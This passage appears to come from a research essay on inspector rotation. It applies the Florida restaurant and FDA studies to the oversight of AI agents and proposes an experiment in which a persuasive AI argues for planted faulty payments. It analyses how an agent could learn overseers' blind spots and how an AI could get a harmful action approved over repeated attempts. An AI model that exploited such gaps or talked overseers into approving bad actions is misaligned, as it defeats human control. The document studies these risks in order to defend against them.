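Tiredness cannot explain the drop in reported violations on repeat visits either. The average gap between inspections was 184 days, long enough for an inspector to visit about a hundred other restaurants. If she had simply grown used to the checklist, she would also have reported fewer violations at restaurants she was visiting for the first time. The cause must be her history with the restaurant or how the state assigned her to it.

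### Four explanations

Jin and Lee argue, without a statistical test, that restaurants did not win leniency from inspectors with money or favours. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, which averaged $861. A separate branch of the agency set the amount, and the restaurant could appeal. A bribe would therefore have bought little, and an owner willing to pay one should have done so on the first visit. This is a good argument against bribery and the reciprocity it depends on, but a weaker one against goodwill, since an owner can be pleasant without spending money. The timing is also some evidence against goodwill, because most of the drop followed a single meeting.

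The state might also have sent new inspectors to dirtier restaurants. Jin and Lee found that ten more violations at the last inspection lowered the chance of a new inspector by about 1.4 percentage points, though critical violations raised it slightly. They then used only the changes of inspector that they could predict from recent retirements and hiring among local inspectors, which restaurants could not influence. The estimated effect of a new inspector barely changed for critical violations and nearly tripled for non-critical ones. The second estimate looks unreliable, but it should have shrunk if selective assignment had produced the original effect. The gap also appeared when they compared restaurants with similar chances of getting a new inspector.

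Two explanations remain, and they are harder to separate. The restaurant may adapt to its inspector. If she is strict about bathrooms and relaxed about food temperature, the staff will scrub the bathrooms and neglect the fridge until a different inspector checks the temperature. Or the inspector may look less closely once she knows the restaurant. On her first visit she looks everywhere because she doesn't know where the problems are. On later visits she goes back to the places where she found problems before.

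Adaptation depends on how much the new inspector differs from the previous one, whereas closer attention on a first visit does not. Jin and Lee used this difference in a model that, in simplified form, is

log(expected violations) = a·N + s + b·(s − s′) + other factors.

N is 1 if the inspector is new to the restaurant and 0 if she is returning. Her usual strictness, s, is estimated from her reports on all restaurants, and s′ is the usual strictness of the inspector who made the previous visit. The other factors include the restaurant, the month and the number of visits the previous inspector had made. If a new inspector is exactly as strict as her predecessor, the term with b is zero, and any extra violations she reports raise a, which stands for attention. If she is stricter, a restaurant that prepared for her predecessor should do worse than one that expected her, which would make b positive.

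Jin and Lee estimated the model separately for critical violations, non-critical violations and risk factors such as food kept at the wrong temperature. They found little adaptation. An inspector who normally reported 65% more critical violations than her predecessor found only another 1.9% because the restaurant had not expected her. The estimate of b was close to zero for risk factors and negative for non-critical violations.

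The attention effect was much larger. A new inspector reported 17.5% more critical violations, 14.6% more risk factors and 12.7% more non-critical violations than the previous inspector returning for a second visit. Jin and Lee conclude that declining attention accounts for about half to two thirds of the original 27% gap.

But Jin and Lee did not measure attention, and the term a captures everything about a first visit that the rest of the model misses, including any adaptation that differences in strictness do not reveal. Two inspectors can report the same number of non-critical violations but care about different ones. Jin and Lee therefore reran the model on four single items. A new inspector's lead was 16.7% and 10.8% for two risk factors, close to the 14.6% for the whole category. For the cleanliness of two kinds of surface, it was 3.8% and 9.0%, compared with 12.7% for non-critical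 violations overall. Jin and Lee take this as evidence that inspectors' preferences for particular items explain only a small part of the effect, but for the two kinds of surface, those preferences could explain about half.

The same model also estimates the effect of fatigue. Each inspection an inspector had already completed that day lowered the number of violations she reported by nearly 4%, so she reported about 14% fewer at the fifth restaurant of the day than at the first. This drop is about as large as the increase from sending a new inspector. An agency could reverse some of it by shortening the working day, without reassigning anyone.

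### Rotation compared with training

Jin and Lee used their estimates to simulate other ways of running the inspections. In one simulation, they assigned inspectors at random within each district, which raised the share of first visits from 27% to over 80%. In two others, they kept the actual assignments but changed how strict the inspectors were, making them all as strict as the average inspector in one and as strict as the strictest in the other.

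| Average violations per inspection | Critical | Risk factors | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual inspections | 1.62 | 2.54 | 3.75 |
| Random assignment | 1.90 | 2.92 | 4.17 |
| Everyone like the average inspector | 1.49 | 2.53 | 3.50 |
| Everyone like the strictest inspector | 5.02 | 8.81 | 9.38 |

Random assignment increased reported violations by 11% to 18%, mostly because inspectors paid closer attention on first visits. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one produced an increase 12 to 17 times as large. Jin and Lee calculate that, for critical violations, random assignment is better value than training inspectors to be that strict if the training would cost more than 12 times as much.

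Training is unlikely to triple what the average inspector reports. Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, in *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, examined more than 14,000 inspections of drug factories by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some investigators were 30% more likely than the median one to impose a sanction and others 20% less likely, and the differences depended partly on their training. Training can therefore change how strict people are, but these results fall far short of showing that a course could have such a large effect.

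The simulation of random assignment also assumes that people would behave as they do now. An inspector who knew she would probably never return might not bother to learn the layout. A restaurant might clean everything if it expected a different inspector every time. Jin and Lee acknowledge that random assignment would also require more travel, leaving time for fewer inspections.

The benefit of rotation also depends on changing inspectors very often, because most of the drop in reported violations occurs by the second visit. After that, reports fell by only 0.7% to 1.8% per visit. If inspectors find 17.5% more critical violations on a first visit and all later visits are alike, an agency that replaces inspectors after every fourth visit will find only about 4% more than one that never replaces them.

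### Factories and workplaces

The effect was smaller among auditors who check working conditions for international brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Audit teams reported 4% fewer violations (about 6.2 instead of 6.5) if at least one member had audited the factory before. The audit company assigned people mainly by language and availability, so selective assignment is unlikely to explain the difference. The effect may be smaller partly because a team with a returning member could also include newcomers, as in partial rotation.

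Factories also improved over time, regardless of who audited them. Auditors found about 0.9 fewer violations at a factory's second audit than at its first, and 2.8 fewer at its fourth, after allowing for whether an auditor had returned. Anyone who compared only early and late audits would have blamed familiarity for a drop in violations that seems to have been mostly real improvement. Ko, Mendeloff and Gray (2010), in *The role of inspection sequence in compliance*, likewise found that the number of violations at US manufacturing plants fell by 28% to 48% from the first workplace safety inspection. An AI can improve in the same way when its developers correct the faults that overseers report.

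Several managers of audit companies told Short and colleagues that sending the same auditor back could also make an audit quicker and cheaper, because she already knew the site and its staff. The study did not measure this saving, which could pay for more audits.

### More reports and better reports

A new inspector who reports more violations may be finding more real ones, or may be readier to call something a violation. Suppose 10 of the 55 items in a restaurant are really in violation. A returning inspector reports six of them and wrongly reports two other items, eight in total. A new inspector reports 9.4, which is 17.5% more. If she looks more closely and makes no more false reports, all of the additional 1.4 are real. If she is no better at telling violations from acceptable items and only reports them on weaker evidence, about 0.6 are real and 0.8 are false. The Florida data don't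 show which case is right, because nobody checked the kitchens independently.

The number of violations an inspector reports may be a poor measure of inspection quality. Florida inspectors who had done 30 or fewer inspections reported 18% to 27% more violations than experienced colleagues. Short and colleagues point to earlier research by Bardach and Kagan, who found that inexperienced inspectors tend to cite everything because they lack the confidence to judge which violations matter.

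In a study of workplace inspections in California from 1991 to 2007, the research institute RAND found that injuries fell more after visits by more experienced inspectors, as an earlier national study had found. This may be partly because less effective inspectors leave the job sooner. Experience here means time in the job, not familiarity with one workplace, so the finding is evidence against replacing experienced overseers with beginners, but not against rotation. RAND also notes that research had not shown that injuries fall more when inspectors cite more violations, although one dissertation it describes did find this, except among the inspectors who cited the most.

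The best evidence that familiarity harms accuracy comes from factories that make medical devices. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared seven years of FDA inspections with later product recalls. Inspection results predicted recalls reliably at first, but became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning. Whatever the inspection found, the rate of recalls was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a factory than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. Siemsen told Today's Medical Developments that factories may relax their standards once their managers know the investigator.

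The figure for third visits is less certain, because only 171 of the 4,767 inspections in the study's appendix were third visits. Investigators may also have returned more often to factories that already had problems, which would raise recalls even if familiarity did no harm. According to DOTmed (2017), the researchers estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%. This estimate assumes that familiarity causes the extra recalls, which no trial has tested.

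### Predictable checks on an AI

Adaptation had little effect in Florida, but it could matter more with an AI. A restaurant learns what its inspector cares about from one report every six months or so. An AI agent may get hundreds of decisions a day from the same overseer, though it can learn from them only if it keeps a memory or its developers train it on approvals.

Suppose an agent writes software that could have a fault in any of five places, and its overseer has time to check only two and always checks the same two. Training on his approvals will discourage faults in those two places and do nothing about the other three. Eventually he may reject almost nothing, even though the software is no safer in the places he skips. This can happen even if the agent has no plan to deceive him and he neither likes nor trusts it.

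Suppose there are five overseers, and each part of a proposal where a fault could occur is routinely checked by two of them. If one overseer is chosen at random to judge each proposal, there is a 40% chance that the overseer will check the part containing a given fault. This works only if the overseers have different habits and the agent cannot tell who is on duty. Training them all to follow one short checklist would make their decisions more consistent, but the agent could then learn the whole group's blind spots as easily as one person's. Changing overseers every Monday would help less than choosing one at random for each proposal, because the agent could spend the rest of the week learning the new overseer's habits.

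A single overseer could get the same 40% without rotation by letting a computer pick the two places he checks each time, and he would stay familiar with the agent. He would not have a newcomer's fresh attention, which had a much larger effect in Florida. But inspectors there had lost most of that freshness by their second visit, and it is unclear whether the equivalent for an overseer is his second day with an AI or his second proposal.

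## Designing an experiment that rotates overseers of a persuasive AI

None of the studies of persuasive AI rotated their participants, and the studies of rotation had people judge other people. The experiment proposed here would combine the two by testing whether overseers approve more bad proposals the longer they work with the same persuasive AI, and whether rotation prevents this.

### The task and the groups

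Participants would oversee an AI that pays invoices for a fictional company. They would approve or reject each payment the AI proposes, and could first check the contract, the supplier's record and earlier invoices. Each participant would work alone for 20 sessions over four weeks, judging 40 payments per session. The researchers would plant a fault in four of the 40, such as a price above the contract or a bank account that doesn't belong to the supplier. The main outcome would be the share of these faulty payments that participants approve.

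The persuasive AI argues for every payment, sound or faulty, and answers the overseer's objections. If it argued only for the faulty ones, overseers could learn to reject whatever it argued for. The neutral AI sends messages of similar length and answers questions about the records, but never recommends a decision. Hackenburg and colleagues used neutral conversations for the same purpose in their experiments.

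The researchers assign each participant at random to one of five groups.

| Group | AI | Overseer | AI's notes on the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Persuasive | Same AI for 20 sessions | Kept |
| B | Persuasive | New AI after every five sessions | Kept until he moves |
| C | Persuasive | Same AI for 20 sessions | Erased after every session |
| D | Neutral | Same AI for 20 sessions | Kept |
| E | Neutral | New AI after every five sessions | Kept until he moves |

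In an office, rotation usually brings a new person to the AI. In this experiment, each overseer in groups B and E moves to another AI instead, which keeps the total workload equal. Everyone judges the same 800 payments on the same screen, so tiredness and habituation to the prompt should be similar in all groups. The researchers assign equal numbers of non-rotating overseers to each of the same four AIs, in case one is more persuasive than the others.

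The neutral groups show how much of any benefit from rotation depends on the AI being persuasive. If rotation cut false approvals by 15 percentage points with the persuasive AI and by 10 with the neutral one, two thirds of the benefit would come from something else, probably less complacency.

Group C lets the researchers separate the effects of changes in the overseer from the effects of what the AI has learned about him. For the other groups, they could copy the summaries that Kirk and colleagues used, which recorded each participant's preferences and feelings and the advice he had received. When an overseer moves, his successor's AI should start without notes on the previous overseer, because it could otherwise reuse arguments that had worked before. The table gives some possible results for the end of the month.

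| A: stays | C: stays, notes erased | B: rotates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 22% | The overseer has changed, and erasing the notes does not help |
| 40% | 22% | 22% | The AI exploits its notes, and erasing them is enough |
| 40% | 30% | 22% | Both contribute |
| 22% | 22% | 22% | Influence does not grow with tenure |

If the second row were true, an employer could erase the notes and keep an experienced overseer.

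The persuasive AI must try to persuade, and some models refuse. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed several models to argue for conspiracy theories. GPT-4o tried in 97% of conversations, with or without its safeguards, but the newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused. Researchers running a rotation experiment would need to check the transcripts for refusals, because if the AI refused, its group would resemble the neutral group.

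A larger trial could also vary whether overseers look for signs of honesty or signs of dishonesty. Or it could have two people review each payment and replace only one of them. Each addition would require more groups.

### Planted faults and feedback

Some of the design's details come from an experiment on repeated persuasion in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Each student then discussed five of them, one after another, with the same AI. The AI argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

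When students learned the right answer after every conversation, they adjusted their trust in the AI. On questions where the AI disagreed with them, the AI that was always right persuaded 80% of students in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For the AI that was always wrong, the share fell from 56% to 35%. Without feedback, students did not learn which AI to trust. The AI that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

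Overseers in the proposed trial should not learn the right answers until the end. Feedback alone could make them more resistant to persuasion, and real overseers seldom get it promptly.

The difficulty of the planted faults must also stay constant over the month. Jones and colleagues chose the fifth question from those the student had been least sure about, and on that question the AI that had always been wrong succeeded 61% of the time, up from 35%. People are easier to persuade when they are unsure, so the rise is weak evidence of the effect of a fifth conversation. When the researchers tested their questions on 90 other students, the share who answered correctly ranged from 19% to 88% across questions. Researchers should test the faulty payments on people who work without an AI, and then assign the payments to sessions at random.

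Each session includes 36 sound payments to measure how often overseers wrongly reject them. In a small precedent, *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students accepted or rejected eight AI writing suggestions, four sound and four flawed. Suppose overseers who stay approve 40% of faulty payments and reject 5% of sound ones, while those who rotate approve 22% and reject 15%. Per session, rotation would prevent about 0.7 false approvals and add 3.6 wrongful rejections. Sensitivity (d′) would be slightly lower with rotation, at 1.81 instead of 1.90, so rotation would have made people stricter without making them better at telling faulty payments from sound ones.

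The experiment should ask overseers how much they trust the AI only in the last session, because asking every week could make them suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly did not ask participants whether their partner was human, because the question could have affected later conversations.

For similar reasons, overseers should not have to record their own verdict before they read the AI's message. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this step to keep people from anchoring on the AI's view. It would show exactly when the AI changed someone's mind, but it might also protect people from the influence the trial is meant to measure.

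### How influence could accumulate

A simple model shows how large the benefit of rotation might be. Let p be the probability that an overseer approves a faulty payment and t his tenure with the AI. The model adds a constant amount per earlier session to the log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(0.20/0.80) + 0.05t

A newcomer approves 20% of faulty payments, and every session with the same AI raises the odds of approval by about 5%.

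| Earlier sessions with the same AI | 0 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False approvals | 20% | 23% | 29% | 35% | 40% |

After 20 sessions, an overseer who is never rotated approves about 40% of faulty payments. If the employer brings in a new overseer every five sessions, nobody has more than four earlier sessions with the AI, so the rate never exceeds about 23% and averages 22%.

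The 0.05 figure is an assumption, and existing evidence gives little reason to expect influence to grow at that rate. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the AI was usually high from the start and fell when people saw evidence of errors. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, misleading advice lost some of its influence with repetition. But both experiments took place in a single sitting, so they could not have detected influence that grows over weeks.

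The benefit of rotation depends on how quickly the rate rises as well as how much. Suppose the rate jumps from 20% to 40% after one session and then stays there. Overseers replaced every five sessions would spend one session at 20% and four at 40%, averaging 36%, so rotation would achieve very little. Restaurant inspectors changed in roughly this way, with most of the drop in reported violations coming by the second visit. Researchers need to plant faults in every session to tell a jump from a slow climb.

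### When rotation does harm

Rotation can make things worse if the AI's influence on an overseer does not accumulate and overseers differ in how easily they approve bad proposals. Suppose half of overseers are strict and approve 1% of bad proposals, while the other half are lenient and approve 19%. The average is 10%, and these rates don't change with experience. An AI makes ten attempts to get something harmful approved, and one success is enough to cause a disaster.

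With a fixed overseer, the AI has an even chance of facing a strict one for all ten attempts. The probability of at least one success is

1 − ½(0.99¹⁰ + 0.81¹⁰) ≈ 0.49.

If the employer draws a new overseer from a large pool for each attempt, every attempt has a 10% chance, and the probability is

1 − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

A strict overseer who stays for all ten attempts blocks every one about 90% of the time, while a lenient overseer does so only 12% of the time. If the overseer changes after each attempt, all ten will be strict in only about one run in a thousand, so the AI is almost certain to face at least one lenient overseer.

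The expected number of false approvals is one in both cases. With a fixed overseer, they are concentrated among lenient overseers, who often approve several bad proposals. With new overseers, they are spread out, so more sequences of ten attempts include at least one. If each false approval wastes the same amount of money, rotation does not change the average loss. But rotation makes harm more likely when one false approval is enough to cause it, for example by letting the AI send confidential files to an outsider.

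Even occasional rotation has most of this effect.

| Overseers sharing the ten attempts equally | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one success | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The gap narrows if the effects of persuasion accumulate. If each earlier attempt adds 0.05 to a fixed overseer's log-odds of false approval, his probability of at least one false approval rises from 0.49 to 0.52, still well below the 0.65 for a series of newcomers. The increase would have to be about 0.24 per attempt, nearly five times as large, for the two risks to be equal. Rotation might therefore clearly lower an employer's average false approval rate while raising the risk of even one disastrous approval.

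A trial that compared only averages would miss this problem, because both arrangements average 10%. The researchers should also report how much individuals differ, and use those differences to calculate the chance of at least one success under each arrangement.

If people do differ this much, selecting overseers would help more than rotating them. A strict overseer who stays for all ten attempts has only a 10% chance of approving at least one. Planted faults can identify strict overseers, because only about 2% of them would approve at least two of 20 faulty proposals, compared with about 92% of lenient overseers. Real people will not fall into two neat groups, so the test would work less well in practice. Questionnaires may also help. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who scored high on a scale of how much they enjoy thinking resisted persuasion best.

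### How many people the trial needs

Researchers learn less from 20 decisions by one person than from single decisions by 20 people, because a lenient overseer tends to be lenient throughout. The within-person correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 when one person's decisions are no more alike than those of different people, and 1 when each person always decides the same way. *Game-based training of selective voluntary motor control in children and youth*, a plan for a trial of movement exercises, corrects for this by multiplying the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of measurements per person. With 20 planted faults and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so one person's 20 decisions provide about as much information as four independent ones.

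The number of people needed per group to distinguish false approval rates of p₁ and p₂ is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m.

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size. To distinguish 40% from 22%, the trial needs about 100 independent decisions per group, or 24 people after the correction. To distinguish 25% from 20%, it needs about 1,090 independent decisions, or roughly 260 people. With the smaller effect, the log-odds grow by about 0.014 per session instead of 0.05.

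The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Within-person correlation | People per group, 40% against 22% | People per group, 25% against 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | about 160 |
| 0.2 | 24 | about 260 |
| 0.4 | 43 | about 470 |

A pilot study should estimate the intracluster correlation. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, note that for yes-or-no outcomes the sample-size calculation needs this correlation on the scale of proportions, not log-odds, and that its value varies with how common the outcome is. In the example with strict and lenient overseers, the correlation is only 0.09.

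Planting 80 faults per person instead of 20 would reduce the number of people the trial needs by only an eighth. Hemming and Taljaard likewise advise that, in trials that randomise hospitals or schools, adding more of them increases power more than enlarging each one. A test before the trial is cheaper than recruiting more participants. If everyone first judges a set of payments without an AI, the analysis can adjust for how lenient each person was at the start.

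The estimate of 24 is also optimistic because, in the accumulation model, overseers who stay approach 40% only at the end of the month. They average 37% on the 20 faults planted in the last five sessions, which raises the required sample to 33 people per group. Over the whole month they average 29%, compared with 22% for those who rotate, and the trial needs about 115 people per group even if it counts all 80 faults.

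Showing that rotation helps more with a persuasive AI than with a neutral one takes even more people, because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four groups. If both neutral groups stayed at 20%, the trial would need about 43 people per group to detect a difference of 18 percentage points between the two effects of rotation, and about 500 per group to detect a difference of 5 points. Five groups would therefore need about 215 or 2,500 people in total. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour. At that rate, if each session lasted 45 minutes, wages would be £180 per person, or about £39,000 for the smaller trial and £450,000 for the larger.

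These formulas are approximations. Hemming and Taljaard recommend simulating the trial when outcomes are rare or samples are small. Liu and colleagues did this for their quiz, which had a simpler design.

### Carryover between copies of one model

In a crossover trial, each overseer would work under both fixed assignment and rotation, serving as their own comparison. The trial would need at most half as many participants as one that assigns each person to a single arrangement, according to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*. However, an overseer who came to trust an AI during a month of fixed assignment might start the next month too lenient.

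*Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* describes the usual remedy for carryover effects, a washout period without treatment that lasts until the earlier effect has gone. Pharmacologists can base its length on how fast the body clears a drug. Nobody knows how long an overseer's trust in an AI takes to fade, so it is safer to keep each person in one group.

Carryover can still occur within the rotated groups. If the four AIs are copies of one model, an overseer may recognise the same turns of phrase and extend his trust to each new copy. If a session with an earlier copy counts half as much as one with the current copy in the accumulation model, a rotated overseer would approve 31% of faulty payments by the twentieth session, instead of 23% without carryover. If it counts fully, he would approve 39%, the same as an overseer who never rotated.

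Distrust of one AI can also spread to others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 684 people read about an AI or human assistant that either sabotaged its colleagues' work or behaved normally. Sabotage by an AI made them think worse of AIs in general, but sabotage by a human did not affect their view of humans in general. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes related research in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. An overseer who catches his first AI promoting a faulty payment may therefore be stricter with the next three. Both findings concern damaged trust, so they are weaker evidence that trust built over several sessions spreads in the same way.

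The researchers could measure carryover by giving half of the rotated overseers four copies of one model under different names, and the other half four models from different developers. If false approvals return to 20% after a move to another developer's model but not after a move to a copy, employers gain nothing by rotating people among copies.

As a further check, the researchers would add a twenty-first session in which half of group A, chosen at random, moved to an unfamiliar AI. Everyone in the group would have the same experience of the task, so a lower false approval rate among those who moved would mean that the influence was tied to the old AI.

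### Dropout and contact between overseers

Dropout can look like accumulation. In the example with strict and lenient overseers, suppose half of the strict ones tire of arguing with the AI and quit. The average false approval rate among those who remain rises from 10% to 13%, although no individual's rate has changed. If the people who quit would have stayed in the trial with a neutral AI or with a new AI every week, researchers would wrongly conclude that rotation prevents accumulation.

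A month-long trial can keep most of its participants. Kirk and colleagues paid bonuses for completed weeks and allowed one missed session a week, and they lost about 9% of participants, with no difference between groups. Carrillo and colleagues lost more than two thirds of their registered users over four sessions. Researchers running the rotation experiment should compare dropout between groups and check whether those who left had been unusually strict in their early sessions.

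Overseers who talk to each other could make the groups behave more alike. If someone in group A hears from a colleague in group B that the AI promotes faulty payments, he may become as careful as a newcomer. Hemming and Taljaard point out that such contamination predictably shrinks the measured effect. If it shrank the difference by a tenth, the trial would need about 23% more people.

Assigning whole teams to the same group would prevent most of this, but the trial could need more people. For example, it would need 45% more with teams of ten whose members' results have a correlation of 0.05. Recruiting strangers online and assigning them individually is probably better. But real colleagues talk at a handover, so a later trial could test whether a predecessor's advice makes a newcomer more careful or more trusting.

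### Consent and debriefing

Participants cannot know in advance which payments are faulty or whether their AI has instructions to mislead them. Jones and colleagues told people on the consent form that the study involved some deception and promised a full explanation at the end. They also warned participants that the adviser might be wrong. Such warnings may make overseers more careful than they would be at work, but every group would receive the same ones.

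The researchers can limit the harm by limiting what the AI argues for. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of AI with hidden incentives, excluded extreme and illegal harms. False claims about a fictional company's invoices should do little damage outside the trial, provided the AI does not also teach people false rules about real payments. Restricting the AI to accurate statements would be safer still, but the experiment would then test a weaker persuader. When Costello and colleagues added this restriction, the average increase in belief in a conspiracy theory fell from about 12 points to less than 5 on a 100-point scale.

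There is good evidence that a thorough debriefing can correct false beliefs. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, an AI raised belief in a conspiracy theory by about 14 points. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points and ended about 6 points below its starting level.

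The AI that promoted conspiracy theories also increased people's trust in AI generally, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. A debriefing that only listed the faulty payments might leave some of that trust in place, so the debriefing should also explain that the AI was instructed to persuade. Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues noticed when their AI was often wrong, but thought honest error was about as likely as deliberate deception.

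Kirk and colleagues gave participants educational material every week, but in this trial a weekly list of faulty payments would act as feedback and change how overseers judged later payments. The corrections therefore have to wait until the end of the month, a delay that single-session studies avoid. Anyone who leaves early should receive them immediately, since people who quit because the AI troubled them may need the explanation most. Participants should always have a button that stops the session and alerts the researchers, as they did in the study by Kirk and colleagues.

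Running the trial among a company's own employees would be more realistic but harder to justify. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to evaluate performance. They add that such measures become less useful once people work towards them. An employee who feared losing their job might learn to spot planted faults and neglect real ones. If the trial recruits employees, the researchers should withhold individual results from the employer and let people decline without their manager finding out.
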